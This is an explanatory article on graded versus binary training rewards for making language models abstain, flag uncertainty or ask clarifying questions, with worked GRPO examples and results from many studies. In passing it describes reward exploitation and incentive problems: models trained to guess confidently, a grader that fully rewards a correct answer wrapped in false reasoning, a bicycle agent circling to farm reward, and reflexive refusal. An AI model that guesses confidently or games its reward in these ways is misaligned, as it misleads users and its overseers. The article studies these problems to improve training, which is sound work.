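# Graded Rewards for Response Behaviour versus Right-or-Wrong Rewards in Training Language Models to Handle Uncertainty

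## Right-or-wrong rewards and why they favour guessing

A graded reward is a training score that depends on the kind of response a language model gives, not only on whether its final answer is right. A correct answer might earn the most, an "I don't know" somewhat less, and a wrong answer the least. Some schemes also separate an error that the model flagged as doubtful from one that it presented as fact. When developers train models to reason, they mostly use a binary reward, which has one value for a correct final answer and another for anything else. The main complaint against this reward is that it trains models to guess, and researchers have proposed graded rewards as a replacement.

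### Training on checked answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Every possible response to a question therefore has some probability, and the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy in reinforcement learning. During training, the model generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable.

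For mathematics, programming and some factual questions, an ordinary program can score a model by comparing its final answer with a stored one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines this binary reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer, ignoring formatting, and 0 otherwise. A large part of the appeal is that nobody has to grade the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% when it was trained with rewards for correctness and for keeping to the required format. Any replacement for the binary reward has to preserve gains of about that size.

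Guo and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of G responses, 64 of them in the original experiments, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the mean of the G rewards and s is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more probable and a negative one makes every token less probable, with a larger advantage in either direction having a stronger effect. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and it usually includes a penalty, called the KL anchor, for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift.

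Suppose G is 8 and two responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. A response's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the other responses to the same question. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the question affects the update only through the pull of the anchor. (Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) Dividing by s also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. This bias becomes more troublesome when there are more than two reward values.

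### Why a guess always beats an abstention

Let p be the probability that a model's best guess is right. Under a binary reward, a right guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0, so the expected reward for guessing is p. Abstaining, for instance by writing "I don't know", scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected reward of 1/365.

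*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this argument. It calls a grader binary if it gives every response either 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. The test-taker knows this rule but not the right answer. Whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader would accept, the response with the highest expected score is never an abstention. The proof assumes that every question has a right answer among the possible responses, so at least one response has a positive probability of being correct and therefore an expected score above 0. On a question with no right answer, guessing and abstaining both score 0, and the binary reward favours neither.

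Kalai and colleagues focused more on evaluation than on training. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading with no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth, WildBench, offered partial credit at best. They argued that because developers choose between models and methods partly by such scores, the whole field selects for confident guessing, much as an exam without penalties for wrong answers encourages students to bluff. The argument extends easily to training, where the score acts on the model directly. Vempala extended it this way in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, describing how the later stages of training penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

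GRPO does not calculate expected rewards, but a worked example matches what the argument predicts. Suppose the model's eight responses to a hard question are one correct guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The correct guess has an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven responses have −0.38 each. The average advantage is +0.23 for the five guesses and −0.38 for the abstentions, so the update shifts probability from abstaining to guessing even though four of the five guesses were wrong. If all five had been wrong, all eight advantages would have been zero. Under this reward, an abstention can therefore have a negative or zero advantage but never a positive one, and nothing in the procedure apart from the anchor favours abstaining.

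### Coverage, risk and calibration

Kalai and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how accuracy alone hides the harm done by guessing. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly, and Model B is identical except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. For example, suppose A faces 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 48 right. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%, and its risk, the error rate among those answers, is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Model B gives the same 60 answers, guesses at the other 40 and gets 6 of those right. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 46%, but it ranks higher under a binary score because it has 54 correct answers to A's 48.

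Real models show the same pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered, for a coverage of about 37% and a risk of about 57%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and left only 2.6% unanswered, for a coverage of 97% and a risk of 79%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy even though it makes nearly four times as many errors.

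Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. Model A, which gets 48 of its 60 answers (80%) right, is calibrated on them if it states 80% confidence in each. Model B, which gets 54 of its 100 answers right, is overconfident by 26 points if it does the same. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

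A binary reward ignores stated confidence, so it should improve calibration only by accident. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. On the training task, the gap narrowed from 0.53 to 0.37 while accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, most likely because accuracy moved closer to confidence that had been too high all along. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the gap widened from 0.40 to 0.46. The trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

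### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measures most directly how this training affects abstention. The researchers needed questions to which "I don't know" was plainly the right response, so they made answerable questions unanswerable. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems from a collection of about 40,000 competition problems by deleting a necessary condition, blurring a quantity, introducing a contradiction, referring to an object that the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. For example, one original problem concerns the 1000-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015; the altered version mentions only "some positive integers", so the answer is no longer determined. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged about 87% of the alterations successful, so the training data contain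 a fair amount of noise. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

Shi and colleagues trained four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group mean. The models are small and well behind the current state of the art, and the results date from 2025. The researchers report that standard training on answerable problems could cut refusal rates (the share of unanswerable questions that drew an "I don't know") by more than 80%. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08. Most of the models were already poor at this before training, with average refusal rates of 0.2 or less.

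Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares each model after standard training and after training on the mixture. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are.

| Model | Refusals, altered maths problems | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
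|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

The effect on the three larger models is very large and does far more than return them to where they started. The smallest model barely responded until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. The loss of accuracy is harder to judge because the AMC test has only 40 problems, so a fall of 0.08 is about three of them. The smallest model lost the most on that test while learning almost nothing about refusing. The losses are clearer when unanswerable problems make up 50% of the data. Average accuracy on answerable problems then fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for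 Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but it is unclear whether the mixture taught them this. The reward still had two values, and "I don't know" still earned 0 on an answerable problem that was merely too hard for the model. The models were therefore rewarded for spotting defective questions but had little reason to admit ignorance on sound ones. The exception is a model that could not tell the two apart and knew only that one problem in ten was defective. It would earn an average of 0.1 by abstaining and 0.9p by answering, where p is its chance of solving an answerable problem, so abstaining would earn more when p was below one in nine. The study also included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to write "I don't know" in reply to anything outside mathematics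 would have had a perfect score on SelfAware.

Other experiments support the basic finding on questions that do have answers. *KARL* (2026) reports that binary rewards raised accuracy, including on tasks unlike the training data, but eliminated abstention. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small Qwen3 model on logic puzzles with a binary reward and a prompt that expressly permitted "I don't know". The model hardly ever abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. They also told eleven leading models of the time that wrong answers would be penalised by up to 100 points each. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which is plausible, although the experiment varied only the prompt.

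Not all models guess habitually. GPT-5-mini, for example, left many questions unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues stated the credit for abstaining in the prompt, four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as that credit rose. But they still guessed too much, and when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four scored worse than a model that abstained on every question.

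A binary reward can still be defended, because training can reinforce correct answers only when the model attempts them, and a model that learns early to abstain will produce fewer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) examines this danger under a strict length limit, where a model can avoid being wrong by running out of space before it submits an answer. In a group with no correct answers, a binary reward leaves every advantage at zero. A penalty for errors scores failed attempts below non-submissions, so the update favours not submitting. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training with a penalty can lead to either solving the problems or not submitting, depending on which behaviour develops faster, while a binary reward eventually leads to attempting and solving everything. This result is idealised, since real question sets contain items that a model will never get right.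 In the paper's experiments, though, training with a penalty did produce more truncated responses and fewer correct submissions. Ranking "I don't know" above a wrong answer removes the reward scheme's bias towards guessing, but it remains to be seen whether models then guess less in practice and how many correct answers are lost.

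## Behaviour categories and the reward values given to them

A graded reward has three parts: a list of behaviour categories, a test that puts each response into one of them, and a number for each category. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, define this formally. They divide the set of all possible responses into categories that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. If B(τ) is the category of a response τ, and V(b) is the value of category b, the reward is

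R(τ) = V(B(τ))

The same formula covers binary rewards, which have two values, and graded rewards, which have at least three. If a category depends on whether the answer is right, the test B also needs the question and a stored answer.

Tong and colleagues work with problems that lack a premise needed for a unique answer. For example, a problem might require the duration of a 120-kilometre journey but omit the speed. Asking for the speed earns 1.0, answering "120/v hours, where v is the speed" earns 0.6, and abstaining earns 0.3. "Two hours, assuming 60 km/h" earns −0.3, and a bare "two hours" earns −1.0. The order reflects a value judgement that asking does most to obtain the missing fact, a formula at least preserves the useful reasoning, and abstaining is safe but unhelpful. Tong and colleagues chose the numbers to express this order rather than fitting them to data.

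GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, so adding a constant to every value, or doubling them all, does not change the advantages. The values +1, 0 and −1 are therefore equivalent to 1, ½ and 0, and a value of 0 is not neutral in itself. Schemes are distinguished by the order of their categories and the relative size of the gaps between the values.

### Three levels

The three-level reward predates its use with language models. In *Learning When Not to Answer*, Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) trained an agent to answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. If the graph has no direct link between France and its capital, the agent might go from France to its president, Macron, and then to Paris, where he lives. Earlier agents of this kind always answered, earning 1 for stopping at the right entity and 0 otherwise. Godin and colleagues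 added a "no answer" node that the agent could reach from anywhere. They gave 10 for a correct answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for an error, values they chose by a coarse search. They report that rewarding "no answer" as much as a correct answer does not work, because the agent learns to choose "no answer" every time. With the three-level reward, the agent declined about 42% of the questions in a public dataset. Its precision on the rest rose from 25% to 40%, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

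Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *TruthRL*, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model's score is its weighted accuracy plus its weighted abstention rate minus its weighted error rate. The default weights are 1, 0 and 1, so the average training reward equals the score. Whoever deploys the model chooses the weight on abstention, since a medical service and a trivia game would set it differently.

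Mohamadi and colleagues instead vary the error penalty, using values of +1, 0 and −λ, where λ represents how serious an error would be in the intended use. They trained models with λ between 0 and 20. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) credit the 2019 work, keep +1 and −1 fixed, and vary the abstention value from −0.95 to 0.3 across their experiments. Both methods change where abstention falls between an error and a correct answer. A penalty of λ = 3 puts it three quarters of the way up, as would an abstention value of 0.5 between −1 and +1. On this scale, the 2019 agent's "no answer" was only 1% of the way up, so its designers treated declining as barely better than being wrong.

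Some schemes let the abstention value depend on the question. In *TIAR* (2026), it is +1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed, which is no more than an error earns. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, bases the value on how often an earlier version of the model failed the same question, and subtracts a penalty that changes during training. Wei and colleagues also tried a variant in which abstention earns the full +1 on questions that the model got wrong in all 256 trial responses. These designs are stricter than a fixed value because they treat "I don't know" as good only if it is true.

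### More than three levels

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DeepSeek-R1, train a model to flag its uncertainty while still giving an answer. The model can write a marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, at any point in its reasoning. The rewards cover four categories: 5 for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. An unmarked error scores lower than a marked one because the marker lets another program step in and look up evidence.

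Two further schemes concern questions that the model should not answer as they stand. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) rewards clarifying questions in a dialogue. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for abstaining and correctly naming what is missing. The table lists the reward values in each scheme and the method used to classify responses.

| Scheme | Values, highest first | What decides the category |
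|---|---|---|
| Godin and colleagues | correct 10; "no answer" 0; wrong −0.1 | the entity where the agent stops |
| Wei and colleagues | correct 1; abstention 0; wrong −1 | comparison with a stored answer, and a check for abstention |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | correct 1; abstention 0; broken format −0.5λ; wrong −λ | text inside answer tags or a box |
| Jha and colleagues | correct 1; abstention adjustable; wrong −1 | option letter or boxed text |
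| Guo and colleagues | plain correct 5; flagged correct 3.5; flagged error 0; silent error −2 | answer key, plus string match for the marker |
| Tong and colleagues | question 1.0; formula 0.6; abstention 0.3; stated assumption −0.3; silent invention −1.0 | behaviour classifier |
| Zhao and colleagues, before the last turn | question covering everything missing 1.0; covering part 0.8; covering nothing −0.8; answering −2.0 | model judge with a checklist |
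| Zhao and colleagues, last turn | correct 1.0; wrong −1.0; still asking −2.0 | model judge with the answer and checklist |
| Liang and colleagues, answerable questions | correct 1; wrong 0; "I don't know" −1 | symbolic comparison, plus string match |
| Liang and colleagues, unanswerable questions | abstention with the right explanation 1.0; other abstention 0.3; anything else 0 | string match, then a verifier model |

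### How a program classifies a response

The simplest way to identify abstentions is to restrict what the model may write. Jha and colleagues add "I Don't Know" as a fifth option to four-option medical questions, so the model abstains by choosing a letter. For open mathematics problems, they ask the model to write the phrase in the answer box. A few lines of code can recognise either form.

Guo and colleagues search the response for the marker and compare the final answer line with the key. The answer counts as correct if it matches the key exactly after formatting differences are removed, or if its word-overlap score is above one half. Because the marker is a fixed string, the program doesn't have to interpret ordinary hedges such as "probably", which are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that about 75% of models' wrong answers contained no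 hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and the degree of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

The classifier checks only the final line of a response, so it misses errors in the text above it. One of Guo and colleagues' own examples of a plain correct answer concerns the element with the symbol Te. The model answers "tellurium" without a marker and earns the full reward of 5, even though it explains that the element came from copper ore in the Ural Mountains, when it came from gold ore in Transylvania.

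Where a category depends on meaning, such as whether a clarifying question asks for the right thing, the designers use a second language model to judge it, and that model's mistakes become part of the reward. Tong and colleagues used a model to check that their altered problems were unanswerable, and its precision against human labels on 556 problems was 94.4%. At that rate, about one in eighteen of the problems it passed would have been answerable, and training on those would reward the model being trained for asking a needless question. The evaluation also risks circularity because, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, the same five categories define both the reward and the benchmark score. On that benchmark, their version of Qwen3-8B scored 51.7, a version trained to say only "I don't know" to defective problems scored 48.7, and one trained on answerable problems alone scored 8.7. Because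 of the shared categories, the three-point lead over plain refusal is weak evidence of more helpful behaviour.

Every scheme also needs a reward value for responses that fit no intended category, such as those cut off at the length limit. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which reimplements the three-level reward of Wei and colleagues as a baseline, gives −1 to anything other than a valid correct answer or a valid abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues give a broken format half the penalty of a wrong answer, and on their logic puzzles this includes any response longer than 4,096 tokens. The model is then penalised less for failing to finish than for being wrong, a danger that *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* examined.

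### AskBench: rewarding the right question

Zhao and colleagues built AskBench, a set of 800 test dialogues, by altering ordinary questions. A language model removed or blurred essential details in half of them and inserted confident false claims in the other half. One original question concerns a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. The altered version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain and asks for the diagnosis. Each item has a checklist of what is missing, which in this example includes the patient's age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the heart trace.

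The training dialogues follow the same pattern. A frozen judge model classifies each message as a question or a final answer. It marks the checklist items that a question targets, then plays the user and reveals only what the model asked for. A question about the patient's age alone would earn 0.8, and one covering all four items would earn 1.0. A question about the patient's occupation would earn −0.8. An immediate diagnosis would earn −2.0, whether or not it was right. The model must answer in the last turn, and asking another question there is penalised by 2.0.

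With these values, the penalty for answering too early is twice the penalty for answering wrongly at the end. A partial question gets nearly the same reward as a complete one, so the model is rewarded mostly for asking something relevant and only slightly more for being thorough. Zhao and colleagues set the values by hand and did not test how much the results depend on them.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward raised its accuracy on the dialogues with missing details from 33% to 62%. The share of final answers that the model gave only after obtaining every missing item rose from 21% to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from 2025, reached 57% accuracy but obtained every missing item in only 12% of cases. The trained model asked superfluous questions in only 3% of these dialogues. A second version, trained on dialogues with false claims, corrected every false claim before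 answering in 89% of such dialogues, up from 19%, but asked superfluous questions in 46% of them.

The model trained on missing details did worse on questions that need no clarification. On IN3, a separate set of user requests, it answered only 62.5% of clear requests directly, while the original model answered all of them directly. The sample may have been tiny, since all the reported rates for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, but a drop is what one would expect from a reward that never gives a positive value to an answer before the last turn.

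Other results call for caution. The version trained on false claims also rose from 31% to 78% on the original GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It has only seven billion parameters, yet it scored higher than GPT-4.1, which got 70%. Better questioning cannot explain the gain, because the original questions had no missing information. Overlap between training and test questions or lenient grading seems more likely. The same judge model supplied the rewards, the simulated user and the main scores. Checks with other judges supported its grading of final answers but did not cover its marking of individual questions.

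### Abstain-R1: rewarding the right reason for abstaining

Liang and colleagues start from the objection that a model can learn to say "I don't know" as a reflex. One of their examples gives cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y, which can't be answered because y is undefined. A model that abstains and cites a problem with x is right to refuse, but for the wrong reason, and the user learns nothing from its response.

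The reward scores both format and content. For format, a response earns 1 if it puts the reasoning in its own tags and the final answer or "I don't know" in a box. For content, on an answerable question, a correct answer adds 1, a wrong answer adds 0 and "I don't know" subtracts 1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" adds 0.3, and correctly stating what is missing adds another 0.7. A symbolic mathematics tool checks the answers. To check explanations, the program rewrites the question to ask why it cannot be answered, and a three-billion-parameter verifier compares the model's reason with a reference. Liang and colleagues chose a strict verifier to make the reward harder to exploit.

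On answerable questions, this order reverses that of the three-level reward by ranking a needless "I don't know" below an error. The scheme therefore gives a model no reason to admit that a sound question is too hard for it. It does not favour indiscriminate refusal either, because abstaining is worthwhile only for a model that can recognise a defective question. About 30% of the questions in the reinforcement learning stage were unanswerable, so a model that could not tell the two kinds apart would average at most 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 by always abstaining and at least 0 by always answering (leaving aside the format reward, which is the same for both).

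Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate about 4,600 worked responses by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, and then underwent GRPO on the altered mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, mixed with sound ones. The table shows percentages on Abstain-Test, about 2,900 questions that Liang and colleagues assembled largely from the same sources as the worked responses.

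| Version | Correct, answerable | Needless "I don't know" | Abstains, unanswerable | Abstains with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Imitation stage only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| No imitation stage | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| No reward for the reason | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
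| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The improvement over the original model is large, and some of it carried over to benchmarks not used in training. The share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 82% to 91% on SelfAware and from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA. On Abstain-Test, the small model also gave the right reason more often than DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was 46.5%. But prompting can work as well as training. With five worked examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave the right reason for 60.1% of the unanswerable questions and answered 70.8% of the answerable ones correctly.

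The reward for the right reason, the scheme's most distinctive component, seems to have contributed little. The model explained about 78% of its abstentions correctly without it and 81% with it. The version trained without the imitation stage shows that most of this skill came from imitating DeepSeek-V3. Abstain-R1 preserves the original model's performance on answerable questions, as Liang and colleagues say. But the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy, so learning to abstain left the model about ten points below what it could have achieved.

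The penalty for needless abstention had a clearer effect. When Liang and colleagues removed it, "I don't know" and a wrong answer earned the same reward on answerable questions, and the model abstained needlessly on more than a third of them. Penalties of 0.5 and 1 gave similar accuracy, 57.1% and 57.2%.

### Should a flagged correct answer earn less than a plain one?

Under Guo and colleagues' values, a right answer earns 1.5 less if the model flags it as uncertain. This can seem unfair to a model that is right half the time on some type of question and says it is unsure. It is doing what its designers want, yet it earns less for its right answers than a model that answers as if it were sure.

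*ConfClip* (2025) defends the lower rank by analogy with a student whose hesitant right answer is probably a lucky guess, so training should not strongly reinforce the reasoning behind it. The analogy is less persuasive for a marker that the model chooses to write, because an equally lucky guess without the marker earns the full 5. A better defence is that the lower reward keeps the marker informative. If flagging did not reduce the reward for a right answer but still raised the reward for an error from −2 to 0, the model would earn most by flagging everything. The honest model in the example loses 7.5 points by flagging its five right answers but saves 10 by flagging its five errors, whereas the bluffer takes the full penalty for unflagged errors. Confidence-based marking, an examination method that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies to language models, has the same structure. A right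 answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks at low, middle or high confidence, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6.

The right size for the discount is less clear. Guo and colleagues first gave a flagged correct answer only 1 and a silent error −1; under the final values, the model flagged more of its errors, but also more of its answers in general. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses an evaluation measure that gives full credit to a plain correct answer, partial credit to a flagged error and none to a flagged correct answer, which the paper treats as needless doubt that may confuse users. This makes sense in a measure that counts the flag as an abstention, but it would be a perverse training reward, because a model that had already written the flag would get a higher reward for following it with a wrong answer. In training, a flagged correct answer therefore has to receive less than a plain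 one and more than a flagged error.

There is little evidence on how needless hedges affect readers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges on people. When the researchers hedged only errors, people's acceptance of correct responses hardly changed (79% against 74%). Hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty fell on 29 errors and 13 correct responses. Acceptance then dropped by about 16 points on the hedged errors and by 18 points on correct responses overall, but neither drop was statistically significant. These results are consistent with hedges making people distrust correct answers as much as wrong ones, but the study is too small to establish this.

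### Should abstaining earn more than a flagged error?

Tong and colleagues give abstention a higher reward (0.3) than an answer that rests on a stated assumption (−0.3). Their problems have no determinate answer, so a definite answer is unsupported even when the model states its assumption. This ranking is harder to justify for questions that do have an answer, because a flagged guess may be right, and even a wrong one, unlike "I don't know", gives the reader something to check.

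Guo and colleagues' scheme has no category for abstention. "I don't know" on the answer line would not match the key, so it would earn 0 with the marker and −2 without it. A guess with the marker earns 3.5 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it can never do worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about binary grading. Guo and colleagues' scheme gives the model a reason to show doubt, but still none to withhold an answer. Abstaining can be the best choice only if it earns more than a wrong answer with the marker.

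Whether abstention should rank above a flagged guess depends on how the guess will be used. Mohamadi and colleagues value abstention as a signal to pass the question to another model or to a person. The marker on a flagged guess can trigger the same hand-over, and Guo and colleagues use theirs to start a search for documents, so the need for a signal does not favour either behaviour. The two have different effects when nobody acts on the signal. A program that copies the final answer into a database and drops the marker will store a flagged error as a fact, while an abstention leaves the field empty. Designers who expect careful readers can therefore defend the flagged guess, and those who expect automated or hurried use have reason to rank abstention higher.

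*I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. The prompt also asks any model that abstains for its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so the reader gets both a clear refusal and a candidate answer. These points are part of the prompt and are not a training reward. A training reward with the same design would need to score the guess separately, because otherwise nothing in training would keep it accurate.

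## Why more reward levels can give a stronger learning signal

The usual argument for graded rewards is that they distinguish responses that a binary reward scores the same, which gives the training algorithm more to learn from. In making this argument, researchers often call the rewards dense, fine-grained or shaped, terms taken from older work on reinforcement learning. These terms describe different properties, and most graded rewards have only one.

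### Dense, graded and shaped rewards

The first property is when the reward arrives. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes text generation as a chain of decisions. The state is the question plus the text so far, each action adds one token, and the reward is usually 0 until the response is complete, which makes it sparse. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, for example from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. Dense feedback can show where a solution went wrong, but the step scores take a lot of work to produce. They can also teach a model to insert empty logical connectives that only make its reasoning look careful.

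Fineness of grade is the number of values that a finished response can receive, and it is independent of density. A reward can be dense but coarse, such as a 0 or 1 after every step, or sparse but fine, such as one of four values at the end. Guo and colleagues' reward is sparse, even though the model writes its marker in the middle of the reasoning. The program scores only the finished response, and it checks whether the marker occurs, not whether it is next to the faulty step. GRPO then gives every token of the response the same advantage. Most other graded rewards also arrive once, at the end, though Zhao and colleagues' dialogue scheme is a partial exception because it scores each turn.

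Shaping, in the strict sense, means adding rewards that guide learning without changing which policy is best. Other added rewards can change the best policy. For example, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

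Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the added reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the reverse. The form is also necessary: any other addition can change the best policy in some problem, unless one assumes more about the problem. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them is harmless too, as in GRPO.)

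The proof is easiest to follow when γ is 1, as it usually is for language models. Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the question, 0.7 after a promising first step, 0.3 after a poor second step and 0 at the end. The added rewards are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, which sum to −0.2. Any other route from the same question would also sum to −0.2, because the intermediate potentials cancel and leave only the final potential minus the first. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states that, for language-model agents, the shaped objective equals the original one minus a constant that does not depend on the policy. Likewise, an agent riding a bicycle in a circle loses on the way back the added reward it gained on the way out.

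*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard condition for this cancellation in tasks that finish, which is that the potential is 0 in every final state. If final states have different potentials, the sum depends on where the agent finishes, and the best policy can change, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out.

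A graded reward breaks this condition because it amounts to a binary reward plus a bonus or penalty that depends on the finished response. Consider a question that a model answers correctly 30% of the time. A binary reward always favours guessing. With Wei and colleagues' values of +1, 0 and −1, guessing earns −0.4 on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is best. The designers want this change. A potential-based addition could not produce it, because it would leave the best policy under a binary reward in place, and that policy never needs to abstain.

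Much of the literature uses "shaping" more loosely. Yang and colleagues apply it to bonuses for response length and format, which carry no such guarantee, and several designers of graded rewards apply it to their own schemes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) is more careful and notes that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action is preferred. Some recent work uses potentials in the strict sense. *SHAPE* (2026) uses them to reward segments of a model's reasoning. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on predicted length, but warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. These rewards are dense and address a different problem than graded rewards do.

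### The argument for finer grades

The claim that more levels give a stronger signal therefore has to rest on fineness of grade alone. Stated in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards in a group of responses to the same question.
2. Under a binary reward, a group with no correct answer contains no such differences.
3. Groups of this kind make up a large part of training.
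4. Wrong responses differ in ways that matter, for instance in whether they admit doubt.
5. A reward that gives different values to those responses restores the differences.

It follows that a graded reward can extract a useful update from responses that a binary reward wastes.

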